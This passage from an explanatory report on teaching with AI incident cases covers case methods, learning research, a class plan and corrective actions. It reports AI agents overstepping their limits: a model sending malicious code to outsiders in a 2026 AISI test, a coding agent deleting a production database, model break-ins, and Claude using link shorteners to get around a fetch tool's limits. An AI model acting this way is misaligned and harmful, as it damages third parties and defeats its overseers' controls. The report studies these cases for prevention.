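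Other studies of restructured conferences have similar limits. Dermody, Thorne and Morrison (2025), in *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference*, introduced a standard template at an American hospital and judged the presentations on eight aspects of quality. In Peru, surgeons sent a set of forms and rules of conduct to ten hospitals in 2016. *Standardization of Trauma, General Surgical Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* compared surveys taken before and three years after this change. In the later survey, surgeons more often named "improve the system" as the purpose of the meeting, but they reported lower attendance. In France, Lecoanet, Vidal-Trecan and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences*, asked participants how they thought the meetings contributed to quality and safety, but such opinions are only level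 1 evidence.

François, Prate and colleagues (2016), in *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences*, followed 59 conferences at three French university hospitals for a year and recorded which improvement projects the hospitals carried out. Completed projects are a much better measure than satisfaction, although a hospital can complete a project without making patients any safer.

*The impact of goal directed morbidity and mortality conferences on patient outcome* (Elmenshawy, Fayed and colleagues, 2016) tracked deaths and adverse events in two intensive care units in Egypt before and after they introduced blame-free conferences. Of the 4,589 patients, 1,456 (31.7%) died. The study had no comparison group of similar units that kept the old meetings, so it can't separate the effect of the 18 conferences from any effect of new staff, new equipment or healthier patients.

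After a century of morbidity and mortality conferences, nobody knows which format works best. De Vos, Verhagen and Hamming (2023), in *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, attribute this partly to a lack of objective measures of success. *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* acknowledges that there is little evidence on hard outcomes, such as deaths, yet calls the conferences "arguably a fundamental tool". They may well be, since doctors surely learn something from discussing their own patients. But an AI company that copied the format would be relying on a respected custom that has not been proven to work.

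Including several disciplines in case conferences seems sensible even without trials. Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, point out that most conferences around surgery still involve a single discipline, although safety depends on the whole team. In the benefits case, a meeting of only the vendor's engineers would discuss why the system treated a change of address as fraud, but the engineers might never learn that office rules made staff stop the payment first.

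### Business

Business schools had no published judgments to draw on, so they had to write their own cases. Wallace Donham, a lawyer who became dean of Harvard Business School in 1919, persuaded a marketing professor to turn a planned textbook into a collection of business problems. He also funded a research bureau that wrote cases for the school's courses from 1920 to 1925.

Donham wanted a case to end without revealing what the businessman chose, and to include irrelevant facts so that students practised finding the ones that mattered. Harvard's cases still follow this design. A typical case has 10 to 20 pages of text and 5 to 10 pages of figures, and puts the reader in the position of a manager who has to make a decision with incomplete information.

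Business students spend at least two hours preparing, often in small groups, and arrive with a recommendation. One student opens the class by defending theirs for five to ten minutes. The professor then asks the other 80 or so the same question and tries to get them arguing with each other. Participation can count for half the grade. Unlike a law professor, a business professor usually finishes with a list of clear lessons.

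This format is a good way to show why a bad decision once looked reasonable. A case about the fatal Uber crash in Tempe could stop in autumn 2017, when the company was deciding whether to reduce the number of people in each test car from two to one. Students would see Uber's practical reasons for the change alongside its record of drivers using their phones. Some would probably vote for the change, and would then find it harder to think that the people who made it were fools.

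The case method trains students to diagnose a problem, persuade others and act under uncertainty, but Garvin thinks it does little to teach caution. Professors reward decisiveness, students seldom change their minds in public, and positions tend to harden as debate goes on. These habits would be dangerous in a team deciding whether to launch an AI product, because the best decision may be to wait for another test.

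Donham, the method's founder, may have had doubts about it himself. According to downes.ca's *The problem with Harvard Business School case studies*, Todd Bridgman and his co-authors studied Donham's writing and letters. They argue that his views on business education kept changing and contradict the idea that managers should learn everything through cases.

A school that writes a case from interviews and internal documents normally needs the company's permission to publish it. This arrangement gives the writer access that few journalists get, but it also lets the company block an embarrassing account. A company is presumably happier to approve a case about a success, or about a failure it has since fixed. In 2001, Harvard published a case on Enron's transformation from a pipeline business into a star of the new economy. Enron went bankrupt that December, after its accounting fraud became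 public.

A collection of successes misleads in the opposite way from an incident database. If the cases include bold launches that worked but leave out equally bold ones that failed, students will conclude that boldness leads to success.

Case writers can avoid the company's veto by using only public documents, as they will usually have to do for AI incidents. They lose the inside story, but this still seems the better choice for teaching about failure.

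Controlled research on teaching with business cases is scarce, and most of it measures how students did on a course or what they thought of it. The later success of Harvard's graduates is weak evidence for the method, because the school admits people who would probably have done well anyway. There seems to be no good study of whether managers taught with cases make better decisions at work than similar managers taught another way.

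### What suits AI incidents

The table separates medicine's two formats because they differ on nearly every point.

| | Law | Medicine: classroom | Medicine: conference | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the case? | A judge | Teachers, from patients' histories | Clinicians in the department | The school, usually with the company's approval |
| Do learners know the ending? | Yes | Not until the last instalments | Yes | Usually not during the discussion |
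| Does anybody test the causes? | Mainly those that affect liability | Students compare explanations with later test results | Sometimes, through discussion | Rarely, since the debate is about what to do |
| Best evidence of changed behaviour at work | None from controlled studies | Graduates' own reports after Harvard's randomised pilot | Changes in what doctors discuss, and counts of improvement projects | None from controlled studies |

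The most useful feature to borrow comes from medicine, where teachers give out the story in instalments. AI incidents suit this well because logs and messages are timestamped, so a teacher can show exactly what people could see at each stage. Business cases put students in the decision-maker's position and include irrelevant facts. Both features are worth borrowing, because a real team has to pick one warning out of hundreds of ordinary messages.

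The legal hypothetical, in which a professor asks what would have happened if one fact had been different, may be even more useful for AI than for law. With an AI system, a class can sometimes make its prediction and then run the system again with that fact changed, as long as the same version still exists. If most of the class is wrong, they learn something about the system that discussion could not have taught them. Law professors cannot test their hypotheticals this way, and neither can medical tutors, since nobody can treat the same patient twice.

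In a radiology course that Thistlethwaite and colleagues describe, students received the same X-ray films several times with different patient histories, and had to recognise that the history changed what the films meant. A teacher could similarly present one AI output in two workplaces. A fraud flag is much more serious in an office that stops payment before checking the claim than in one that checks first.

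The hospital conference brings the right people together. If the audience includes someone with authority over the payment rules, a good discussion can lead directly to a change. A company that borrows this format should also invite people from other professions and discuss near misses. It should not make a junior employee defend the decision that went wrong, because others who see this may hide their own mistakes.

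How a session is run also matters. ACU's guide draws on a 2026 review of 25 studies, in which Daly and colleagues tried to explain when case-based learning works in health education. It emphasises authentic cases, teachers whom students find credible, and groups where people feel safe to speak. This suggests that an engineer who has handled an incident would teach it better than a professional trainer reading from slides, but that is only a reasonable guess for working engineers because the review concerns students.

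Case teaching also depends on people taking part. In one study reviewed by Thistlethwaite and colleagues, fewer than 60% of students used voluntary cases, and in another, students did more cases when they were compulsory. These students were training for a profession and had examinations to pass. A product team with a deadline has less reason to open an optional library of AI incidents, so a company that wants its staff to study cases should schedule time for it.

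It is harder to say how much time the benefits office should set aside for case teaching. Cases probably improve knowledge and perhaps critical thinking, at least among students, but nobody has shown convincingly that they change what people do at work. If a single change would remove the danger, such as continuing payments until someone has checked the claim, the office should make that change before holding the class. Case teaching is a better use of time for decisions that no single rule can settle, such as whether a system is ready to launch or how much its operators can be expected to notice.

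## Running a teaching session on AI incidents

A teacher with a good case and ninety minutes still has to decide what to ask students. Students in a graduate course on AI and society at an American university spent their first lecture with the AI Incident Database, and Feffer and colleagues studied the effects. The researchers wanted to make future developers more aware of the harm AI can do, and they probably succeeded, but their worksheet had no question about why an incident had happened.

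### A class that read the database

The session lasted 80 minutes. Each student got a number from 1 to 40 and read the ten incidents on that page of the database, so that they didn't all look at the latest ones. Each student then picked an incident that caught their attention and answered six questions about it: who had published the story, which field it came from, what the concern was, who was responsible, who was harmed, and how the incident ended, including whether anyone faced a penalty. Teams of four then looked for an incident missing from the database and submitted it. The class finished by discussing the database's limitations.

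Thirty students filled in questionnaires before and after the session. Two thirds said it had made them more motivated to take the course. The rest reported no change, because they were already keen and knew of such cases. After the session, more students chose safety or accountability as the most urgent value for responsible AI, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Five of the ten students with earlier training in AI ethics now chose accountability, compared with one of the other twenty.

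This is weak evidence of an effect. The study had no control group, and the students answered the second questionnaire within three days. Two of the three researchers helped teach the course, so some students may have written what they thought their teachers wanted to read. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge these problems and warn against drawing causal conclusions.

A student could have answered all six questions by describing only who was to blame. The questions may have caused some of the move towards accountability. Feffer and colleagues suspect that students moved that way partly because they saw how rarely wrongdoers faced serious consequences. Students had to look for penalties to complete the worksheet. If they had instead had to identify the conditions that made the harm likely, more of them might have ended the session wanting better tests.

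The students also didn't learn how to prevent harm. Most still believed that machine learning experts had a crucial part in preventing it, but one wrote, "I'm not sure how developers may be able to do so." That is a reasonable result for a class meant to raise awareness, but changing what people do at work needs a different design, and psychologists have tested several parts of one.

### Remembering a story without using it

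People often fail to apply a story they know well. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle about a doctor treating a patient with a stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The best answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Fewer than 10% of people thought of this unaided.

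In one experiment, 27 students first memorised three stories. In one story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force on any of the roads would set off mines, so the general sends the army in small groups along different roads to arrive together. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of the students that one of the stories might help with the tumour, and 11 of them solved the puzzle. Of the 15 who got no hint, only three solved it, and two of those three gave partial answers and said they hadn't considered the stories.

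The two groups remembered the general's story equally well, recalling 32 to 34 of its 43 details on average. The students without a hint had the information but didn't see that it was relevant. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that a hint made a significant difference.

In a further experiment, students memorised the general's story without the two irrelevant ones. This time 43% solved the puzzle before any hint, and 76% had solved it by the end. The rise from the earlier 20% to 43% is encouraging but could be due to chance. People who read incident records are in a worse position than either group, because there are well over a thousand records and nobody at work tells them which one matters that day.

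Three less famous results from the same paper are just as useful to a teacher.

- **Working out the answer for oneself may not help.** Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to solve the general's problem before the doctor's. Of the 22 who thought of splitting the army, nine (41%) went on to solve the tumour puzzle. When students in another experiment read the general's solution ready-made, 76% did. Students who invented the solution had usually written down several others too, so the good one may have got lost among them.
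- **Wrong lessons transfer too.** Some students suggested that the general send small groups down the same road one after another. Of these 24 students, ten then proposed spreading the ray treatment over time, which fails because the healthy tissue receives as much radiation as the tumour. Only three of the other 21 proposed it.
- **A vivid case can narrow people's thinking.** Students who had read the general's story and knew it might help proposed 1.17 other solutions to the tumour puzzle on average, compared with 2.12 among students who had read no story.

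A class that concludes "people should check more carefully" may apply that weak remedy in its next project. A team that has just studied a deleted database may look closely for ways data could be lost but overlook ways it could leak.

Gick and Holyoak warn against generalising from a single puzzle and a few stories. Their students also thought they were taking a memory test, which may have encouraged them to concentrate on wording. Engineers who read about an incident to avoid repeating it might do better, but they would have to remember it for months, whereas the students needed the stories within the hour.

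### Comparing two cases

Asking people to compare two cases seems to help them recognise a third. In *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner tested this in real training courses for business students and sales managers. They wanted to teach the contingent contract, a deal whose terms depend on how an uncertain event turns out. For example, a city and a power company that disagree about future oil prices can tie the price of electricity to the price of oil.

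Pairs of participants had about 20 minutes to read two cases of roughly 225 words each. In one, a merchant and a buyer argued over a shipment, and in the other, two brothers argued over an inherited farm. Both disputes ended in a contingent contract. Some pairs had to describe the solution to each case separately, while others had to describe what the two cases had in common. Everyone then negotiated a new deal that did not obviously resemble either case but left room for a contingent contract.

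| Training | Negotiations that used a contingent contract |
|---|---|
| Compared the two cases | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Studied the two cases separately | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| No training | 50 of 213 (23%) |

Participants who studied the cases separately did no better than people who had read nothing, which is a concern for anyone who hands out incident reports one at a time. However, the difference between participants who compared the cases and those who studied them separately just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06). Even among those who compared the cases, most negotiations didn't use the idea.

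The written answers help to explain the difference. All the pairs told to compare the cases connected them, but only 18% of the other pairs did so unprompted, and many of those connections were vague. People who considered each case separately tended to write that family issues are tricky or that both sides should be happy. The equivalent in a class on AI incidents is a lesson such as "AI needs oversight".

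Comparing alone may work better than comparing in a team. In earlier experiments with the same materials, 58% of the negotiations between people who had compared the cases by themselves used a contingent contract, against 24% when people had studied each case separately. Researchers didn't assign people at random between those experiments and this one, so the gap between 58% and the teams' 40% may have other causes. The gap is still a good reason to have students write something before they talk. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, also found that people used the idea more often when they got more help with the comparison.

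*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) pooled 336 tests from 57 experiments, in subjects from mathematics to negotiation. Learners who compared cases scored half a standard deviation higher on average than learners taught in other ways (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). The advantage varied a good deal with how the teacher ran the exercise and when the test took place.

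| Condition | Average advantage of comparing, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Learners looked for similarities | 0.68 |
| Learners looked for similarities and differences | 0.28 |
| Teacher explained the principle after the comparison | 1.18 |
| Teacher explained the principle before it | 0.37 |
| Teacher never explained the principle | 0.47 |
| Test immediately afterwards | 0.57 |
| Test on a later day | 0.22 |
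| Test problem needed little adaptation of the lesson | 0.52 |
| Test problem needed more adaptation | 0.34 |

The drop in this advantage on later days matters most for AI incidents. If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.22 standard deviations on a later day puts the average person who compared cases ahead of about 59% of the others, down from 72% on an immediate test. In many of the 336 tests, the others did no study at all. When they studied the same cases one after another, the advantage was 0.37.

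These rows compare experiments that differed in many ways, so they can't prove that explaining the principle afterwards caused the large gain of 1.18. That figure also rests on only 29 tests. But the advice fits Gick and Holyoak's finding that students often failed to use a solution they had worked out themselves. A sensible teacher would let the class struggle with the comparison and then explain the answer.

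Looking only for similarities is risky with incidents, because two records with matching headlines may have different causes. The teacher can reduce this risk by choosing cases where investigators or first-hand accounts support the stated cause, and by asking about the differences separately later.

Experienced engineers also seem to make sense of an unfamiliar accident by comparison. In *This is How we Debate*, Maslen and Hayes (2020) asked people who worked on gas pipelines to discuss a mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany. The participants told stories from their own work to decide what the collision was a "case of", and so whether it mattered to them. "What is this a case of?" is a good question for an AI class too. But the more senior participants tended to tell longer stories, which is another reason to collect written answers first.

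### Stories of failure and success

A class may not need to study failures, since a story about a team that did everything right can contain the same advice. *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance* (Joung, Hesketh and Neal, 2006) compared the two kinds of story among 59 experienced firefighters who were training to command at emergencies. One group studied incidents in which commanders made errors with severe consequences, while the other studied the same incidents without the errors or their consequences. Joung and colleagues found "some support" for the idea that people learn more from others' errors. According to a later summary in *Learning from others' failures* (Bledow, Carette and colleagues, 2017), the firefighters who read about errors were better at identifying problems and choosing what to do when tested after the training.

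Bledow and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a management course. In one story, an entrepreneur plans to open an expensive coffee shop near a university. In the success version, the entrepreneur learns from a market study that students won't pay the prices, and opens a thriving shop in the city centre instead. In the failure version, the entrepreneur skips the study and the shop closes within months. People who read failure stories thought about them more and applied more of the content to a new task. The benefit was greatest among those who already saw failure as a chance to learn, which suggests a teacher should make it safe to discuss mistakes before presenting one.

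Bledow and colleagues cite a ten-year study of 71 heart and chest surgeons that covered more than 6,500 procedures. The surgeons learned more from their colleagues' failures than from their colleagues' successes.

Together these studies make a fair case for teaching with failures, but the stories in the management experiment were much simpler than most AI incidents. The entrepreneur made one obvious mistake, and the shop closed because of it. This is close to a blame story, and it worked because the researchers had invented the cause and knew it was right. A teacher who tells a real incident in that form may get the same attention and transfer for a wrong lesson.

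These stories all describe failures, so they can't show how often the same decision turns out well, which is why the class also needs some successful cases.

### What students should take away

A quiz on what happened at Tempe or in the July 2026 security test would probably measure the wrong thing. *Tales of disaster* (Rae, 2016) argues that facts about specific accidents are too uncertain to be a learning goal. An accident report is already a reconstruction, and a teacher's story is at least one step further from the event. Rae thinks stories are useful because they give students an experience through which they can grasp the basic ideas of safety science. A realistic story with an uncertain interpretation does this well, while a badly told one becomes an oversimplified explanation from hindsight.

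AI incidents support Rae's argument. Anthropic's explanation of three break-ins by its models relied on the models' stated reasoning, and the company withdrew the explanation in September 2026. A class taught in August to question such evidence, rather than to memorise the explanation, would have been ready for the correction.

A teacher should let students keep the fact sheet in front of them throughout and give no marks for recall. Students still need the facts, because they can't reason about causes if they have the sequence of events wrong. Some facts, such as the open internet connection in the July test, are also virtually certain. But in Gick and Holyoak's experiments, students who weren't given a hint remembered the story well and still didn't use it.

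Teaching students when a lesson does *not* apply is also harder than it looks. In *An examination of learning processes during critical incident training*, Neal, Godley and colleagues (2006) told trainees what kinds of conditions make a decision rule fail. The trainees fixated on those conditions and became worse at spotting others. A teaching supplement should still list some exceptions, because a rule taught without any is worse. But in class, it seems better to ask students for exceptions before showing them the list, and then to ask for one more.

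### Two cases for the session

The plan below uses two incidents from 2026. The main case is the July test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Because AISI ran replays, this case offers answers to "what if?" questions, as few cases do.

The second case is Record 1424, on the coding agent that deleted a production database. The database held about two and a half years of work that students had submitted to an online course platform. The owner wrote in a blog post that the agent was removing duplicate cloud resources when it proposed deleting everything at once, which it said would be cleaner. This sounded sensible, and the owner let it proceed. But by then the agent was working from an old file that also covered the live platform. The hosting company recovered the data about a day later.

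In both the government security test and the incident at the small education business, an agent had trouble finishing its task in the expected way and took a more drastic route. Its access to live systems was wide enough for that route to do damage. In the July test, the code reached a stranger because the agent had access to the whole internet. At the education business, the agent had permission to delete things that nobody wanted deleted.

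The pairing has two weaknesses. The account of the deletion comes from one person, while AISI and Anthropic both published detailed inquiries into the July test. Both cases also involve software agents, so they are less different than a shipment of goods and a family farm. A teacher in a hospital or bank could replace the second case with one from that field, if the evidence supports the same mechanism.

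### A 90-minute plan

The plan combines methods that researchers tested separately, so its overall effect is unknown. It suits groups of about 8 to 30 people, who need no technical background if the teacher explains a few terms.

| Minutes | What the class does | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Reads one page of facts up to the decision | What else would you want to know before you started? |
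| 10–18 | Writes forecasts, alone | Across 122 runs, how many times will a model act against a real outsider? |
| 18–33 | Hears the ending and looks for causes | What could the testers see on the second day? |
| 33–43 | Predicts the results of AISI's replays | If the model learns that its target is a real person, how many of 25 attacks will continue? |
| 43–60 | Reads the second case and compares | What do these two cases have in common? |
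| 60–70 | Writes a causal lesson, alone | Which conditions produced the harm, and how? |
| 70–75 | Hears the teacher's version and revises | What did yours leave out? |
| 75–90 | Answers two unfamiliar cases | What would you change before this goes live? |

The page covers the facts up to the decision, putting students in the testers' position on the day before the test. It describes the planned exercises, the open internet access, the disabled filters and the models' instructions, and gives the reasons for each choice and the risks. It should leave out the mistake that made some exercises impossible, because the testers presumably didn't know about it.

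The page should also leave out the names of AISI and Anthropic. Some students will already have read about the case, and they should mark their forecast sheets so the teacher can set those sheets aside.

Each student decides whether to start the test, change it or cancel it. They then write down how many times they expect a model to act against a real person or organisation, how long they expect somebody to take to notice, and the best reason to think nothing will go wrong. The teacher collects the sheets and writes the range of numbers on the board.

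People in a class about incidents expect an incident, so their forecasts will probably be too pessimistic. The best remedy is to include some cases over the year that end without harm, and to tell students in advance that some will. In a single session, the teacher can only point out the problem.

**The ending.** The teacher tells the rest of the story in a few minutes, including the 19 actions against outsiders, the faulty instructions and the three days before the security team noticed, and hands out a timeline. Students then list contributing factors, starting with the model and moving outwards to the instructions, the network, the testers and whoever oversees them. Good questions for this stage are:

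- Without which of these conditions could no stranger have received the code?
- Which of the reasons on your forecast sheets still seems sensible?
- What else could explain what the model did?

Someone will usually say that the outcome was obvious. Pointing to the range of forecasts on the board answers this better than a lecture on hindsight, which has little effect. If most of the class did predict the attacks, the teacher should accept that the danger may have been easier to see than the testers thought.

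The teacher describes the replays in which AISI gave the model all 16 clarifications, and students write down how many of the 25 attacks they think continued. The teacher reveals that all 25 did, then asks what happened when AISI added a direct order not to attack. With that order, the number fell to three.

This part takes ten minutes and tests the class's theories. Students who thought the model was merely confused have to explain the first result, and those who thought it was beyond control have to explain the second. If the session has to be shorter, this is the part to cut, because the comparison that follows has stronger evidence behind it.

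Students then read a page on the second case, the deleted database, and spend five minutes alone writing down what the two cases have in common, including which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. They continue in pairs, and then the teacher asks the whole class what both cases are examples of. The first answers tend to be broad, such as "AI out of control", so the teacher can ask exactly what the agent could do in each case, why it took that route, and what could have blocked it. The class can discuss the differences between the cases later.

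Each student writes a causal lesson of three or four sentences that would be useful to someone who has never heard of either case. The lesson must state the conditions, the mechanism and a change, and give some evidence. It must not name a person, company or model. This rule is slightly artificial, but it makes a pure blame story almost impossible to write. Students also add one situation where their lesson would not apply.

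Then the teacher reads out a version, which might be:

"An agent that can't finish a task in the expected way may take a more drastic route. It should have only the access that the expected route needs, with backups and other people's systems out of its reach. Having someone approve each step isn't a reliable safeguard, because a drastic step can sound reasonable."

The last sentence comes from the deleted database incident, where a person did see the proposal. Students compare this version with their own and revise. Some will have noticed something the teacher missed, such as the three days when nobody was watching the July test.

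**Two unfamiliar cases.** The teacher hands out two invented cases and does not mention the lesson.

A hospital's AI assistant can move or cancel any outpatient appointment. A manager asks it to find places by Friday for forty urgent patients, but the clinics are full.

A museum uses an AI system to draft the labels for an exhibition. The system cannot change anything else. A curator reads the labels for style and sends them to the printer.

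The lesson applies to the hospital, where the assistant may cancel other people's appointments to make room, but not to the museum, where the danger is that fluent text goes on the wall without anybody checking it against the museum's records. Limiting the system's access would do nothing to prevent that. Without the museum case, a student could get full marks by applying the day's lesson to every case.

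Even without a hint, students will guess that the cases relate to what they were taught in the last hour, so the in-class results are best treated as an upper limit. A fairer test would come some weeks later, during ordinary work.

### Marking the answers

The scheme gives up to 12 points, eight for the written lesson and four for the unfamiliar cases.

| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
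| Conditions | None, or only somebody's fault | One condition | Two or more, at least one outside the agent |
| Mechanism | None | Says that the conditions led to harm | Explains how |
| Change | None, or "be more careful" | A definite rule that people have to remember | A change to the system itself |
| Evidence | None | Supports the main claim | Also says what is uncertain |
| Hospital | Only general advice | Sees that other patients may lose appointments | Also proposes a limit that would prevent it |
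| Museum | Applies the lesson about access | Sees that it doesn't fit | Also finds the missing check |

In the first of two invented answers, a student writes, "The testers were careless and the agent was misaligned. Companies should watch their agents more closely." This scores zero out of eight. It may well be true, but someone at another company couldn't do much with it.

Another student writes, "When an agent has wide access and its planned route fails, it may use that access in ways nobody intended. Blocking everything the task doesn't need would prevent this." This answer gets full marks for the conditions, mechanism and change, but none for evidence. The student could have earned one evidence point by mentioning that the July attacks continued even when the model had been told about its target, and the other by adding that nobody knows how often agents behave this way.

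The forecasts should earn no marks for accuracy, because students would then learn to predict disaster every time. Two people should mark a few of the lessons separately and compare their scores before marking the rest, since "explains how" leaves room for disagreement. In a workplace, it is probably wiser to keep individual scores private and look only at the pattern across the group. If most people lose points on the mechanism, the next session needs more time for the comparison.

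### When the discussion turns to blame

A class can follow the whole plan and still spend the session looking for someone to blame. The teacher will usually hear this in discussion before seeing it in the written work. Students start saying "should have" often and stop asking what anybody could see at the time. The teacher can correct this by asking about the conditions they have left out.

| What a student says | What the teacher can ask |
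|---|---|
| "They should have seen it coming." | What did you write on your forecast sheet? |
| "The owner was an idiot to let it delete everything." | How did the proposal look at the time? Has anyone here approved something similar this month? |
| "The model was misaligned, and that's all there is to it." | Then why did most of the attacks stop when AISI ordered it not to attack? |
| "They need better training." | What would the training have told them that they didn't already know? |
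| "These systems are too complex for anyone to be at fault." | Who decided what the agent could reach, and why? |

The last remark has the same effect as blame, even though it looks like the opposite, because a class that never mentions the testers' choices won't learn from them. Sherratt and colleagues noticed in their simulated interviews that investigators who are afraid to discuss people's decisions criticise objects and paperwork instead.

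The teacher should also watch who is talking. If a manager says early that the owner was negligent, junior staff are unlikely to admit that they would have let the agent proceed too. Reading out a few anonymous forecasts can bring those views into the discussion.

Students can reasonably ask who was responsible. The stranger in the July test had good reason to want an explanation, and some students in Feffer and colleagues' class came away thinking accountability was the most urgent value to promote. The teacher can write such questions on a separate part of the board and return to them after the class has drawn its lessons, or give them their own session. By then the class will know who controlled which conditions and can argue much better about who should answer for them.

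## Turning a lesson into a change in practice

A student who writes an excellent causal lesson in class returns to work the next day with the same tools, deadlines and permissions. The lesson protects nobody until someone changes one of these, and the people who understand the lesson best often lack the authority, money or time to make the change.

Knowing about a danger doesn't reliably protect people from it. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who led his firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had a policy on using AI, and more than 200 people there had received training. He still filed a brief with quotations that did not exist. When he learned of the error, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

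### Strong and weak actions

Hospitals often investigate serious harm with a root cause analysis, in which a small team works out the causes and recommends changes. In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation, an American nonprofit, published guidance called *RCA²*. The second A stands for "actions", because too many of these analyses had led to no useful action. *RCA²* rates corrective actions as stronger, intermediate or weaker, mostly by how little they depend on people's memory and attention. The AI examples below are invented.

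| Strength | Hospital example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger: redesign | Remove unnecessary steps from a procedure | The benefits office keeps paying a claimant until someone has checked the claim |
| Stronger: forced check | Use tubing that fits only the correct connector | A cloud service refuses to delete a live database without a password that the agent doesn't have |
| Intermediate | Add a checklist, improve software or reduce workload | The clerk's screen shows why the system flagged a claim |
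| Weaker: double check or warning | Have a second person recalculate a dose | A second clerk approves every fraud flag |
| Weaker: policy or training | Send a memo or hold a class | An email reminds staff that the system makes mistakes |

The low rank of double checks may surprise people who write AI policies, because "a human will review the output" is often the first remedy they think of. The clerk in the benefits case was already a double check on the AI system. A second clerk would see the same unexplained warning and might well assume the first had looked into it.

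*RCA²* tells each review team to recommend at least one stronger or intermediate action. It also calls for making one person with enough authority responsible for each action, because a task given to a committee can stall without anyone noticing.

The ranking grew out of industrial safety, where a guard on a machine works whether or not anybody is thinking about it. AI agents complicate the ranking because they can look for a way around a barrier. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages. A team should therefore call a software restriction strong only after seriously trying and failing to get a model past it.

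### What hospitals choose

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 root cause analyses from eight years at an American academic hospital. Only 106 proposed any solutions. Of the 731 solutions they proposed, 20% were training, 19.6% were process changes and 15.2% reinforced an existing policy. Training and policy reinforcement are plainly weak solutions, so at least 35% of the total were weak. A process change can be strong or weak, depending on what changes. Several kinds of incident recurred during the eight years, even though the hospital had already analysed them.

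In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (2018), Hibbert and colleagues examined 1,137 recommendations from 227 root cause analyses in Victoria, Australia. They rated 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. Nearly three quarters of the analyses made no strong recommendation.

Lea reached a similar conclusion in a scoping review (a broad survey of existing research), part of the thesis on hospital investigations. Recommendations tended to address what individuals did and neglect underlying weaknesses in the system. The review also found no agreement on how to judge whether a recommendation is effective. This is an important limit on all these counts, because "weak" describes the type of action, and nobody measured what most of the actions achieved. Lea then asked a panel of experts what makes a good investigation or recommendation. Of 92 proposed criteria,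 84 remained after three rounds of voting, far too many for a busy team to use.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), an essay by Peerally and colleagues with no count of its own, argues that hospitals often choose poorly designed controls. It also argues that studying one incident in one organisation at a time makes it hard to fix problems that many organisations share. A benefits office can't retrain its vendor's model, just as a hospital can't redesign a badly designed infusion pump.

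Hospital staff describe much the same difficulty. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* (Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews and focus groups with 99 Australian health workers and managers and 11 international experts. Participants described a "learned powerlessness", in which people had stopped expecting their organisations to accept changes to the system and so recommended weaker actions that needed fewer resources. Of those who answered a survey, 95% thought reviews were valuable for safety, but only 68% thought they helped to prevent a recurrence, and 58% thought organisations consistently accepted the recommendations. These figures may well overstate how well reviews work, because the health services recruited the participants, most of whom worked on such reviews.

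The study by Bierbaum and colleagues suggests that teaching investigators about the hierarchy won't be enough, since many already know what a better recommendation would look like but doubt that anyone would accept it. The study doesn't report what share of recommendations was weak.

### When a team controls only weak actions

A nurse can put up a warning sign today but can't order a new building, and shouldn't have to wait for one before acting. Weak actions such as signs and training are also fast, and some lessons are about missing knowledge. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* who took ChatGPT for a kind of search engine would have benefited from half an hour of training.

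The ranking may also undervalue some actions. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2018), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, studied hospital teams trying to control risks and argued against adopting the industrial hierarchy wholesale. Some changes that it would rank low, such as reorganising how staff work together, can do a lot of good. An AI example is the direct order that stopped most of the attacks in AISI's replays of its July 2026 test, even though an order is only words, much like a warning sign. A few attacks continued, so there is still reason to restrict the network as well.

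Still, teams can be too quick to say "we don't control that". The benefits office can't change the vendor's model, but it does control the payment rule, which caused most of the damage. It also decides whether to renew the contract and on what terms. Weak actions have drawbacks too. Lea mentions a concern that recommendations add to "safety clutter", procedures that take up time without making anybody safer. If an office answers every incident with another reminder, its staff will soon stop reading them.

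A reasonable compromise is to give each weak action an expiry date and send the stronger one to whoever can carry it out. The office could tell clerks today to phone claimants before stopping a payment, and ask the head of benefits to decide within a month whether to change the rule. If the head refuses, the office should record the refusal and the reason in the file, so that the next investigator knows somebody considered the change.

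### Making a lesson binding

Software companies have a well-documented way of turning lessons into changes. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) includes a sample post-mortem for an invented outage of a service that searches Shakespeare's works. The post-mortem ends with a table of actions, each with a type (such as "prevent" or "mitigate"), a named owner and a number in the company's task-tracking system. One action is to build a regression test, which engineers rerun after later changes to check that an old fault hasn't come back. Another is to freeze changes to the live service until a set date, because the service has already used up its allowed amount of failure.

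The sample table has no deadline column, which is worth adding. The invented plan below applies the same approach to Record 1424, in which a coding agent deleted a production database. The company is small enough that the same person might own every row.

| Change | Owner | Deadline | Evidence that it is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's permission to delete live resources | Head of infrastructure | Today | The agent tries to delete a dummy resource and fails |
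| Keep backups in an account that the agent can't reach | Head of infrastructure | One week | Somebody restores the database from them |
| Build an evaluation from the incident | Lead engineer | Three weeks | The old setup fails it |
| Grant no new permissions until the agent passes | Product manager | From today | Each request for permission includes a test result |

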